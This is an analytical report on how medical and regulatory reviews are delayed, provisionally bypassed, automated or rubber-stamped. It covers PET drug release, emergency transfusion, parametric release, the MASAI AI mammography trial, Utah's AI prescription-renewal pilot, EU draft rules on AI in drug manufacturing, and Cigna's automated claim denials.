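American health insurers use a hold called prior authorisation. Naci, Forrest and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of Prior Authorization Policies for New Drugs in Medicare Part D*, describe it as approval the insurer must give before a pharmacy can dispense a prescription. It is common for expensive drugs. In *Factors Associated With Patients Not Receiving Oral Anticancer Drugs*, 70 percent of 1,197 new prescriptions for oral cancer drugs needed it.

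*National perspectives of barriers by insurance and pharmacy benefit managers in pediatric inflammatory bowel disease*, a 2023 survey of specialists, describes 113 children whose insurers had put obstacles in the way of a biologic, a type of drug made using living cells. The median wait for the drug was 18 days, and the median case took three hours of paperwork. Insurers eventually approved 77 percent of the treatments they had first refused. The doctors reported that 60 percent of the children suffered adverse outcomes or a worse quality of life because of the delay.

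The researchers asked doctors on an email list for cases with obstacles, and doctors with a bad experience had more reason to reply. The doctors who replied also judged whether the delay had caused the harm. The survey is good evidence that such cases happen, but not of how common they are.

That requires following all the patients, as *Barriers From Third-Party Payers to Biologic Use in Pediatric Inflammatory Bowel Disease* did for 108 young people who started a biologic at one Connecticut hospital in 2021. Medicaid, the public insurance programme that covered about a quarter of them, refused none. Insurers refused infliximab, which more than half of the patients took, eight times after treatment had been planned. Six of those refusals led to a different dose and two to a biosimilar, a near-copy of the original drug. These results are less dramatic, but the study counted only patients who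 started treatment, so it would miss anyone who gave up before starting.

*The Patient Experience of Prior Authorization for Cancer Care* reports that 22 percent of the cancer patients surveyed said prior authorization had kept them from getting recommended care. The survey used a convenience sample, meaning people the researchers could easily reach, and it couldn't show how the missed care would have affected them. The article also cites research at academic radiotherapy centres, where insurers ultimately approved 85 percent of the services they reviewed. It presents this as a sign that the process only delayed treatment and wasted time.

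That goes too far. Some of the other 15 percent may have been treatments that patients were better off without, and doctors who expect a review may not request doubtful treatments at all, which an approval rate doesn't count. Still, when insurers approve most requests in the end, most of the waiting is done by patients whose treatment the insurers had no lasting reason to stop.

The benefits are also hard to find. *Advanced Therapies for Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, a review article, quotes an earlier review that found a lack of evidence that the current system saves money. The article also reports that 49 of 50 large insurance plans had policies inconsistent with specialists' guidelines for ulcerative colitis. A reviewer who applies the wrong criteria can delay a good treatment even after reading the file carefully.

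### Minutes before the first dose

In an emergency department, a much shorter wait can be dangerous. *Improving Antimicrobial Delivery for Pediatric Patients in ED* (Butler, Nissen and colleagues, 2024) cites guidelines that call for giving a child antibiotics within an hour of recognising septic shock, a collapse in circulation caused by infection. The limit is three hours if an infection is damaging organs but the child isn't in shock.

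A children's hospital in Pittsburgh found that a pharmacist's review doesn't have to take more time than a sick child can spare. Nurses there could take antibiotics from a cabinet in the emergency department without waiting for a pharmacist, and they bypassed the review for 37 percent of orders. The hospital then asked them to wait for the review when possible. Pharmacists moved emergency orders to the front of their queue and started preparing nearly all the intravenous doses themselves.

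*Pharmacy Optimization of Antibiotic Verification and Preparation for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* compares 1,388 orders before the change with 1,157 afterwards. The share of orders that a pharmacist checked before the dose was given rose from 63 to 93 percent. For intravenous drugs, the median time from order to check fell from 21 minutes to 7, and the median time to a patient's first dose rose from 50 minutes to 51. The hospital made far more orders wait for a pharmacist's check with almost no added delay, because it shortened the queue at the same time.

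A few children could have waited much longer than the median, although nurses could still take vials from the cabinet in urgent cases. The project shows that the extra review added little to the typical wait, but it didn't record how many errors the pharmacists caught, so the benefit of the review is unknown.

Review may not be the slowest step. *Optimizing Time to Antibiotic Administration in Children with Possible Febrile Neutropenia* describes a project for feverish children who might have too few white blood cells to fight an infection. The longest part of their wait was for the pharmacy to prepare and deliver the antibiotic.

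Data from one hospital give a rough measure of the trade-off between faster treatment and pharmacist review. *Impact of Autoverification Strategies on Time to Antimicrobial Administration in the Emergency Department* (Vo, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 orders from a period when software could approve them automatically with 150 from a period when a pharmacist had to. Patients got the drug within an hour in 68.7 percent of cases when automatic approval was allowed and 58 percent when a pharmacist had to approve. Pharmacists intervened in 1.33 orders per 100 with automatic approval allowed and 20 per 100 without it.

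With 150 orders in each group, the study is too small to support Vo and colleagues' conclusion that timeliness did not differ. They based it on a gap that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), but a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from no difference to about 21 percentage points fewer patients treated on time. The patients in the two periods also differed in age and type of infection. The count of interventions is also hard to interpret, because a pharmacist may intervene over anything from a dangerous dose to a minor query. The study leaves open whether 19 more interventions are worth perhaps 11 more late doses.

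Researchers can sometimes measure how much time it takes to prevent one error. NEJM Journal Watch reports on five New York emergency departments where software made doctors wait at least 2.5 seconds and confirm the patient's identity before placing an order. Orders for the wrong patient fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. Avoiding each error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, or about 3.2 seconds on each of some 1,670 orders. Unlike a bare timer, this pause gave doctors something to check. Whether the added time is worthwhile depends on the harm the wrong order would have done, so it could be well worth it for a strong opioid but perhaps not for a repeat blood test.

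### The argument about slow drug approval

Critics of drug regulators have long argued that people die because approval is slow, and that regulators have little reason to count those deaths. People can identify the victims if an agency approves a dangerous drug, but if it takes an extra year to approve a good one, some patients die of the disease they already had, and nobody can say which of them the drug would have saved.

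Suppose each good drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and nine out of every ten drugs under review are good (these figures are invented). An extra six months of review would then lead to 500 preventable deaths per good drug, or 4,500 across the nine. The extra time is worth it only if it leads the agency to prevent more than 4,500 deaths from the tenth drug.

The weak point in this argument is that nobody knows which nine are good until the review is done. The argument also depends on how often six more months would expose the bad one, and research on approval deadlines hasn't established whether longer reviews make drugs safer. The critics have a stronger case about queue time, because an agency that hires enough reviewers to start sooner can save lives while reviewing just as thoroughly.

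### A drug that decays before its test is finished

For some drugs, waiting for all the evidence would make the product useless. A PET scan maps where an injected radioactive drug collects in the body. Fluorine-18, a common ingredient in these drugs, loses half its radioactivity about every 110 minutes. After one day, less than one eight-thousandth remains, so the drug would be unusable long before a 14-day sterility test finished.

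The American rule, in the eCFR's *What controls and acceptance criteria must I have for my finished PET drug products?*, therefore lets a producer release a batch before the sterility result is in. The producer must first show that the batch meets every other specification, someone must review the data, and a designated qualified person must authorise release with a dated signature. The laboratory must start the sterility test within 30 hours of the end of production, or later over a weekend or holiday if it can show that the delay doesn't affect the result.

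If the sample fails, the producer must immediately notify every facility that received the drug and give any appropriate recommendations. It must also investigate and tell those facilities what it found.

A second exception covers broken laboratory equipment. If a malfunction makes one of the other required tests impossible, the producer can still release the batch "conditionally". It needs data from preceding batches showing that this one will likely pass, and the batch must meet every other requirement. The producer must also keep a sample, repair the equipment promptly and then run the missing test. Until it has done so, it can't release another batch.

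Some tests have no such exception. The producer must hold the batch if the malfunction prevents the test of radiochemical identity and purity, or if the producer can't determine the drug's specific activity, which is its radioactivity relative to its mass. The eCFR gives no reason for the distinction, but it makes sense, since a good record on earlier batches offers little reassurance when the contents of the current one are unknown.

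### Blood and tissue in an emergency

Before an ordinary transfusion, laboratory staff check that the donor's blood is compatible with the patient's. A patient who is bleeding to death may not survive the wait. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Blood and Blood Components* (2021) requires procedures to speed up transfusion in life-threatening emergencies, and a physician must sign a full written justification.

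The requesting physician may sign before or after the blood is released. Signing afterwards makes the physician accountable for calling the case an emergency, which might discourage careless requests but can't stop a mistaken one. The regulation leaves the details of the faster procedure to each establishment. Hospitals commonly start with group O red cells, which are the least likely to cause a dangerous reaction when the patient's blood group is unknown.

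The rule for human cells and tissue is more explicit about what the doctor must know. Normally, these products stay in quarantine until someone determines that the donor is eligible, which includes screening and testing for infections. The eCFR's *What quarantine and other requirements apply before the donor-eligibility determination is complete* allows earlier use for a documented urgent medical need. The label must then read "NOT EVALUATED FOR INFECTIOUS SUBSTANCES" and carry a warning for the doctor to advise the patient of the risk. The product must also come with the results so far and a list of the tests still to be done.

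The manufacturer must document that it told the doctor the testing was incomplete. It must then finish the determination during or after the use of the tissue and tell the doctor the result. This exception concerns infections that a donor might pass on. A cell therapy grown in a laboratory could also pick up microbes there, and testing the donor wouldn't reveal them.

### When the person who wants to act declares the emergency

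If urgent cases are exempt from a hold, someone has to decide what is urgent, and that is often the person the hold slows down. The Joint Commission faced this problem when it found, during its 2006 inspections, that many emergency departments weren't having pharmacists review orders before patients got the drugs. Robert Wise, a vice president there, explained in *Changes in requirement for ED medication order review* that departments had complained that the review slowed their work and could itself cause safety problems.

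Relias Media's *ED Accreditation Update* reports that an interim rule let pharmacists review these orders within 48 hours after the fact, starting in January 2007. The Joint Commission also began letting the treating practitioner decide which situations were urgent. Its inspectors would accept that decision, according to Relias Media's *What surveyors want to see for review of med orders*.

That is sensible at the bedside, where an outsider can't judge a patient's condition as well as the doctor can. But if nobody questions the label, staff can use it whenever the pharmacy is slow. The Joint Commission's later guidance, *Medication Dispensing*, tells hospitals to review these cases and make sure that staff skip the pharmacist only when it is urgent, not for convenience. It also rules out blanket automatic approval for selected drugs.

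Exceptions to review can grow until they cover most cases. *Retrospective review for medication dose errors in pediatric emergency department medication orders* (Todd, Thompson and Russell, 2020) examined a department where doctors and others placed over 46,000 orders in a year. Software approved about 32,000 of them, or 70 percent, with no pharmacist involved. Many of these may have been harmless, or covered by a separate exception for doctors who oversee the treatment themselves.

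South Dakota uses a different safeguard. Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Pharmacist shall review first-dose prescription drug order* (2000), nobody may take a first dose from an automated dispensing machine until a pharmacist has reviewed the order. Medical staff can ask in writing for a defined number of drugs to be exempt in emergencies. They therefore choose the drugs in advance, and a nurse in a hurry can't add to the list. But a patient may urgently need a drug that nobody thought to include.

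### What the exceptions have in common

All of these are forms of provisional release, in which a decision takes effect before the review is complete and someone has a duty to finish the review and deal with any failure. A full version has five parts: a stated reason why waiting is worse, a smaller check done first, a named person who accepts the risk, a full review completed afterwards, and a way to trace what was released and act on a bad result. The real rules include these parts to different degrees.

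| | PET drug | Emergency blood | Tissue from an untested donor | Urgent drug order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why not wait? | The drug decays | The patient's life is in danger | Documented urgent medical need | Delay could harm the patient |
| Checked first | Everything except sterility | Set by the establishment's emergency procedure | Whatever donor tests are complete | The practitioner's own judgement |
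| Who answers for it | A designated person at the producer | The physician who signs | The doctor, who must be told what is missing | The treating practitioner |
| Afterwards | Sterility test | Signed justification, if not already given | Remaining donor tests | Hospital checks that the exemption isn't a convenience |
| If something is wrong | Producer alerts every facility that received the drug | Records identify who received the blood | Manufacturer tells the doctor | Staff treat the patient |

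The urgent drug order has the weakest first check, since the person who wants to skip the review is also the only one who has looked at the order. Follow-up is easier, though, because the patient is usually still in the department. According to *Change in requirement for ED pharmacy review*, the Joint Commission let nurses give a drug without the practitioner at the bedside but required the practitioner to remain available to treat a bad reaction.

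### When the drug is already in the patient

The last part of the pattern is usually a recall, but a drug can't be recalled once it has been injected. Suppose a PET producer makes one batch a day, enough for 20 patients (invented figures). On Monday, the laboratory starts the batch's sterility test. The batch passes its other tests that morning, and 20 people are injected and scanned. On Saturday, the broth in the sterility test turns cloudy, a sign of contamination. The producer can call every clinic within the hour, but all 20 people received the drug five days ago.

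The call can still help patients who have already received the batch, because a doctor who knows which microbe grew can look for an infection and treat it early. A fast-growing microbe, though, may have made the patient ill before Saturday. The call only helps if the clinic's records show who got which batch, so being able to trace a batch matters even when it can't be recalled.

The late result protects future patients more than it protects these 20. If the contamination came from the equipment and continued all week, the number of people exposed is roughly:

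patients exposed = patients per day × days until someone knows

If the result comes after five days, that is 100 people. If the microbe takes 14 days to show, it is 280. Starting the test 30 hours late would add another 25, which is a good reason to set a deadline for starting it even though the drug has already gone out.

The producer could limit the exposure to 20 by waiting for each test to finish before making more of the drug. The rule for broken equipment works this way, because a repair and a repeat test might take only a day or so. Waiting for each sterility test would close the factory for two weeks after every batch, and patients would go without their scans. The regulation allows the larger exposure instead, and so relies heavily on the factory already being clean.

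That reliance can fail. In 2019, the FDA inspected a PET drug factory in Woburn, Massachusetts, and found disrepair, poor cleanliness and a failed sterility test, according to *FDA WARNING_LETTER*, Global Key Solutions' summary of the agency's letter to the company. Monitoring of the rooms and staff had also shown adverse trends, including spore-forming organisms. Acting on those trends could have protected patients who would otherwise have been injected before any test of the drug itself gave a result.

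Blood banks face both situations at once, because some of a donor's blood may have been transfused and some may still be in storage when a problem is discovered. If a donor later tests positive for HIV or hepatitis C, the Code of Federal Regulations requires banks to have procedures for quarantining that donor's earlier donations if they are still in date. If someone has already received the blood, the bank must have a procedure for notifying that person, their doctor or their legal representative. The patient can then get tested and treated, but detecting the virus before the transfusion could have prevented the exposure.

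## How have reviews been shortened or automated, and what replaced the human check?

Provisional release only postpones a check. Some organisations have gone further and replaced a slow check entirely with a faster one. Some drug factories no longer run the two-week sterility test on certain products, and a Swedish breast-screening trial used one radiologist instead of two for most of the women whose scans were read with the help of AI.

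### Releasing a batch on its sterilisation record

Under parametric release, a company releases a batch without a sterility test on the finished vials, because its records show that the steriliser worked properly. The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018) allows this only for products sterilised in their final container with moist heat, dry heat or radiation. Heat would destroy many drugs, so factories filter them and fill the vials under sterile conditions instead. Those drugs still have to wait for the 14-day test.

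A temperature recorder can replace a two-week test because heat kills microbes at a predictable rate. If D is the number of minutes that it takes to kill 90 percent of them, then:

survivors per vial = microbes at the start × 10^(−minutes / D)

Suppose each vial starts with 100 microbes and D is one minute (both figures are invented). Eight minutes of heating leaves 0.000001 survivors per vial, which meets the usual standard of one non-sterile unit in a million. If a fault cuts the heating to five minutes, about one vial in a thousand will still contain a live microbe. By the earlier calculation, the sterility test would miss this fault 98 percent of the time, but the steriliser's record would show the shortened heating immediately.

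Under Annex 17, if a batch fails its specification for parametric release, the company can't use a passed sterility test to release it, because the passed test is much weaker evidence than the failed record.

The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs, and most of the Commission's conditions concern those inputs. The company has to measure the microbes in every batch before sterilisation, taking vials from where it expects the most. It must identify any it finds, because some form spores that resist heat. It also has to calibrate its instruments, show that the containers stay sealed, and assess any maintenance or changes before release. Two independent systems, either two people or a validated computer and one person, must check the sterilisation record. A Qualified Person still certifies the batch.

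Regulators have to approve all this in advance. Under PIC/S's *Guidance on Parametric Release*, the officials who assess the product and those who inspect the factory decide jointly, and they can withdraw the approval.

Parametric release removes the time spent waiting for evidence, but the batch may not leave two weeks sooner. If the imaginary batch of 10,000 vials had qualified for parametric release, it would have left on about day 12 instead of day 17.5. That is only about 5.5 days sooner, because the investigation into the stopped filling line ran until day 10. To save more time, staff would have had to open the production records earlier.

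Parametric release is one form of real-time release testing, in which measurements during production replace tests on the finished product. For example, a sensor could measure the amount of drug in tablets as a machine presses them. According to the *Guideline on Real Time Release Testing* (2025), this can eliminate some or all of the tests on a finished medicine. The measurements must accurately predict the results of those tests. The certificate then lists the result as "Complies if tested", with a footnote that the test was not run.

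The company needs a plan for when a sensor breaks. But if a working sensor gives a bad result, or its results are drifting towards failure, the company is not allowed to switch back to testing the finished product, because it could then choose whichever method gave a pass.

### Blood results and wristbands

Clinical laboratories have automated a much quicker review, in which a technologist used to look over each blood result before the doctor saw it. In many laboratories, software now releases results that pass a set of rules and holds the rest for a person to review. This is called autoverification. Typical rules check that the analyser passed its latest quality control, that the sample isn't damaged, that the result is within set limits, and that it hasn't changed implausibly since the patient's last test.

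Suppose a patient's potassium was normal yesterday and is dangerously high today. The patient may be very ill, red cells may have burst in the tube and released potassium, or someone may have mislabeled the sample. The software can't distinguish these causes, so it holds the result for a technologist, who can inspect the tube or ask for another sample.

This removes the queue for most results and can give staff longer to examine the rest. In an invented example, five of 1,000 results are wrong, and the rules hold 150 for review, including four of the five. The same staff then have almost seven times as long for each result they review. Whether patients are safer depends on how many of the five errors a technologist skimming all 1,000 results would have caught. If the technologist would have caught two, the rules are a clear improvement, but a laboratory can't know this unless it has measured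 how many errors its technologists catch.

Some hospitals similarly let one nurse with a bar code scanner match a blood bag to the patient's wristband, instead of having two nurses do it. The nurse no longer has to find a free colleague, and there is no second nurse who might defer to a senior one. But the scanner only compares codes. If someone drew the original blood sample from the wrong patient, the bag and the wristband can match and the blood can still be the wrong group. Two nurses reading the same labels would miss that too.

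### The second reader in breast screening

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening, and Lund University notes that these specialists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which scans needed two readers. Software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to examine.

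Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. Random assignment avoids the problem that made hurried radiologists so hard to study, since neither group should have had harder scans.

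An earlier analysis found 44 percent less reading work in the AI group, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If standard screening takes two readings per woman, the AI group averaged about 1.12, so only about 12 percent of women in that group had a second reader.

To check whether fewer readings led to more missed cancers, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

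| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers that were larger or more advanced (T2+) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening wasn't much worse, and decided in advance to accept up to 20 percent more interval cancers. They observed 12 percent fewer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the result met that standard, though not by much. The news site ecancer reports that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, which goes beyond the evidence because the true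 effect could be a small increase.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The table implies that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, while about 82 and 93 appeared between screening rounds. Screening with AI therefore found roughly 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between rounds. Some of the other 65 or so might have been found at the next round anyway. Others might have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding those raises the sensitivity figure without helping her. Later screening rounds could show how many of each there were.

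Even so, this is much better evidence than hospitals have for most double-checks. The AI group needed little more than half as many readings, and the trial ruled out a large rise in missed cancers. At least one radiologist still looked at every scan. The trial doesn't show whether software could safely clear women on its own, or whether the benefit came from the risk scores or the marks on the images.

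### What people needed before they dropped the old check

In parametric release and in MASAI, people gathered the evidence once instead of in every case. A factory proves that its steriliser works and then relies on the recorder's readings. The Swedish researchers enrolled their last women in December 2022 and had to wait about two years to see who developed cancer, but a clinic that adopts the method can give each woman her result without that wait.

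That only works for a narrow task where someone can eventually find out whether the answer was right. It also requires knowing the old check's error rate, because without the 1.76 from standard double reading, the 1.55 would have meant little. And the new cases have to resemble the ones tested, which is why the Commission wants factories to revalidate their processes periodically, and why a clinic that installs a new version of its screening software should ask whether the trial still applies.

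Each replacement also sends certain cases back to people, who must still be available. If the screening software failed one morning, a clinic that had cut its readings by 44 percent would need to do nearly 80 percent more readings to return to double reading. It could not staff that fallback if it had let its spare radiologists go, so it should rehearse the switch. Somebody must also still answer for the result. When a radiologist reads the scan or a Qualified Person signs for the batch, there is less doubt about whom to ask if something goes wrong.

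### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying to automate a less clear-cut decision, whether to renew a prescription. Since January 2026, people there have been able to request renewals from an AI service called Doctronic. The state admitted the company to its regulatory sandbox, a programme that sets aside certain laws so that firms can test new technology. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

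According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), patients upload a selfie and photo ID, and a chatbot asks about their symptoms, other drugs and changes in their medical history. If the chatbot rejects a prescription as ineligible, the patient can have a free video consultation with a doctor. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that a renewal costs $4.

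The plan is to reduce the doctors' role in stages. Doctors first review renewals before they go to the pharmacy. The system then sends the next 1,000 without waiting for approval, and doctors review them afterwards. Finally, the system works largely alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes a check of 10 percent of cases in the second stage and random sampling in the third.

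Accounts also differ on when the first stage ends. Axios reports that doctors must review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, while Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes 250 patients in total. The pilot's slow progress fits Axios' version better, since doctors were still authorising every renewal seven months in. Nonalgorithmic, citing the public radio station KUER, reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. If there were ten drug classes, doctors would have to review 2,500 prescriptions, more than the total number of requests.

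Doctors in the state tried to stop the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter to the state on 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The board argued that a renewal requires a doctor to reassess the patient, for instance for side effects or new drug interactions. The state declined the next day to suspend the pilot because doctors were still reviewing every recommendation (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the AI specialists who oversaw the pilot included no doctors. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

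### How much agreement with doctors proves

The results of the first five months appear good. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to a doctor, who judged about a third of those referrals overly cautious.

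Doctronic has publicly claimed 97 percent agreement. Fierce Healthcare reports a figure of 97 percent that counts every renewal found appropriate by either the first doctor or a second, who looked at the case when the first wanted more information. Second doctors don't seem to have reviewed the cases that the first had approved, so a second opinion could raise the figure but not lower it. Laboratories used to repeat failed sterility tests in much the same way, until the rules changed in 1998.

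It's reasonable to ask a second doctor, since doctors disagree with each other too. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. But the doctors were judging information that the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a patient's dizzy spells, the doctor might see nothing wrong in the file and agree. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The pilot would measure how often that chance is missed only if someone examined the patients separately or followed what happened to them.

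Doctronic also reports no adverse events. When nothing goes wrong in n cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

For 600 renewals, that is one in 200. A doctor also authorised the renewals during the first stage, so a clean record reflects the work of both the AI and the doctor, and is weak evidence of what would happen without the doctor.

Utah has been fairly cautious with Doctronic's AI. On its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. The office has started an independent evaluation and called the AI's excess caution "appropriate and welcome".

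Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. The gain would be limited, because overly cautious referrals make up about 9 percent of all requests (31 percent of the 28 percent that are referred). Tuning would also change the system that doctors have been reviewing, so some of the earlier evidence would no longer apply. In a commentary that TechTarget describes, the legal scholar Michelle Mello warns of a similar problem when vendors make significant changes after adoption with less scrutiny than before.

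Mello also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and leaves patients free to seek any legal remedy but doesn't guarantee that they would win. The state later listed clearer liability terms among its improvements to the pilot.

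### Acne cream and the 95 percent rule

*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah approved three more health pilots in October 2026, this time with outside evaluators. August AI will also renew prescriptions. Nolla Health's software will scan a patient's face, then choose and prescribe one of eight skin treatments for acne. The physical risks are lower than with most of Doctronic's drugs, but Nolla's software writes first prescriptions as well as renewals.

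HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. Physicians check every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400 patients, the software sends prescriptions directly and physicians review them each week. After that, physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10 percent. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says that to move to the next stage, the software must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95 percent of the time and must never miss a "hard stop", a case in which the patient shouldn't have the drug.

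Setting these conditions in advance is sensible, but the results depend a lot on how people count. Doctronic's renewals would fail a 95 percent test if the first doctor's opinion decided it, but pass if either doctor's approval were enough. The hard-stop test also depends on how many patients should trigger a hard stop. If only five of the first 100 should, and the software catches all five, it could still miss up to about 45 percent of such patients in the long run. The company could measure this better by adding invented patients who should trigger a hard stop.

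Monthly sampling is weak in the same way as the sterility test. Suppose the software writes 200 prescriptions a month, two of them wrong, and a physician checks 20. There is about an 80 percent chance that the physician will see neither of the wrong ones. Over a year, the chance of missing every error falls to about 8 percent, but by then 24 patients could have had the wrong treatment. Sampling may be tolerable for an acne cream, but it would be a poor way to supervise a heart drug.

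Each prescription will carry a clinician's name, although no clinician writes it. In the last stage, the clinician may never see nine out of ten of the prescriptions that carry their name. Unless the company gives them the time and power to intervene, their role is likely to be to absorb liability.

### Europe's draft rules for AI in drug factories

European regulators took the opposite approach and proposed excluding some kinds of AI from important decisions. In July 2025 they published a draft of Annex 22, a new part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice that is separate from the EU AI Act. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) goes through the six-page draft.

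The draft covers software trained on data, as long as it no longer changes during use and always gives the same output for the same input. A model that recognises cracked vials in photographs could qualify. Generative AI, including large language models (the technology behind chatbots), "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those that affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability. Factories may use generative AI for other work if qualified staff check that the output is suitable.

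The permitted models must meet conditions much like those for parametric release. The company must define the task, set the pass mark before testing, and test the model on data not used to develop it. If the model's confidence in a case is too low, it should mark the case as undecided instead of giving a prediction. The company must also control changes to the model and monitor whether new inputs differ from those it tested.

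Drapeau argues that several of these conditions don't work for large language models. A company can't show that its test cases were absent from training data it has never seen. A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence, so it may not mark the right cases as undecided. A supplier that runs the model may also change it without the factory noticing. Any of these problems makes past test results an unreliable guide to later performance.

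Many companies objected to banning a whole technology. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports from an April conference that respondents wanted the rules to depend on how critical the task is, what the AI is for and who oversees it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to ask experts what safeguards might make generative AI acceptable. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the first day was public, the second was reserved for the drafting group, and the agency was reassessing its position.

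According to Drapeau, there was still no final text on 11 August 2026, so the exclusion remained the position in the published draft. The EMA's working group planned to send a final version to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year.

The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, which may be harder to comply with than the ban. Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured how often their staff make mistakes. A factory could find out by planting 40 faults in old batch records and asking its reviewers to look for them. If they found 30, their measured detection rate would be 75 percent, though with so few faults the true rate could be between about 60 and 86 percent.

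The same exercise would test the people who supervise the AI. The draft allows a company to test a model less if a person is responsible for checking its output, and calls for the company to monitor that person's performance like any other manual work. Drapeau suggests checking whether reviewers can spot a made-up reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure, because automation bias could make them worse at it than they expect. If they catch only a few of the planted errors, having them review every output won't make up for a poorly tested model.

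## What do laws require of a person who signs off an AI system's decision?

A law that requires a person to approve a computer's decision can't make that person look at the case. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, one of America's largest health insurers, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused through an automated system. The doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, which at that speed took about 100 hours of their combined time.

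Cigna had a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. If a claim didn't match the list, software marked it for refusal and a doctor signed off the refusal in a batch with others. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off 50. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test that showed Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it would have been hard to document one without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Few patients get as far as an outside review, and Cigna expected only 5 percent to appeal.

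Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays and don't stop anyone getting care. But it repeatedly declined to give further details and did not explain what a doctor could examine in 1.2 seconds.

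Before Cigna had the list, a nurse and then a doctor would review a claim before the company refused it. That could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was often cheaper to pay a small claim without review. The cost of review therefore helped protect patients with small claims from refusal. Once a refusal cost almost nothing, small claims became worth refusing. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim.

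Many states already required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refused it on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who was truly rubber-stamping the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. A former Cigna executive said his team had worried about a "legal gray zone", but the company's lawyers approved the idea.

### What the Michigan figures measure

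Crootof and colleagues gave error rates of 93 and 44 percent for MIDAS, Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, but these figures come from two different reviews. A fairer comparison is 85 percent for the computer alone and 44 percent with a human reviewer.

The 93 percent comes from a partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 44 percent comes from a fuller review the following summer, described in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In that review, the agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent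 of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator.

The agency was checking its own findings, so this wasn't an independent audit. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, and the agency was wrong only in finding that they had intended to commit fraud. The distinction mattered a great deal to them because, as Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the penalty for fraud was 400 percent of the amount in question.

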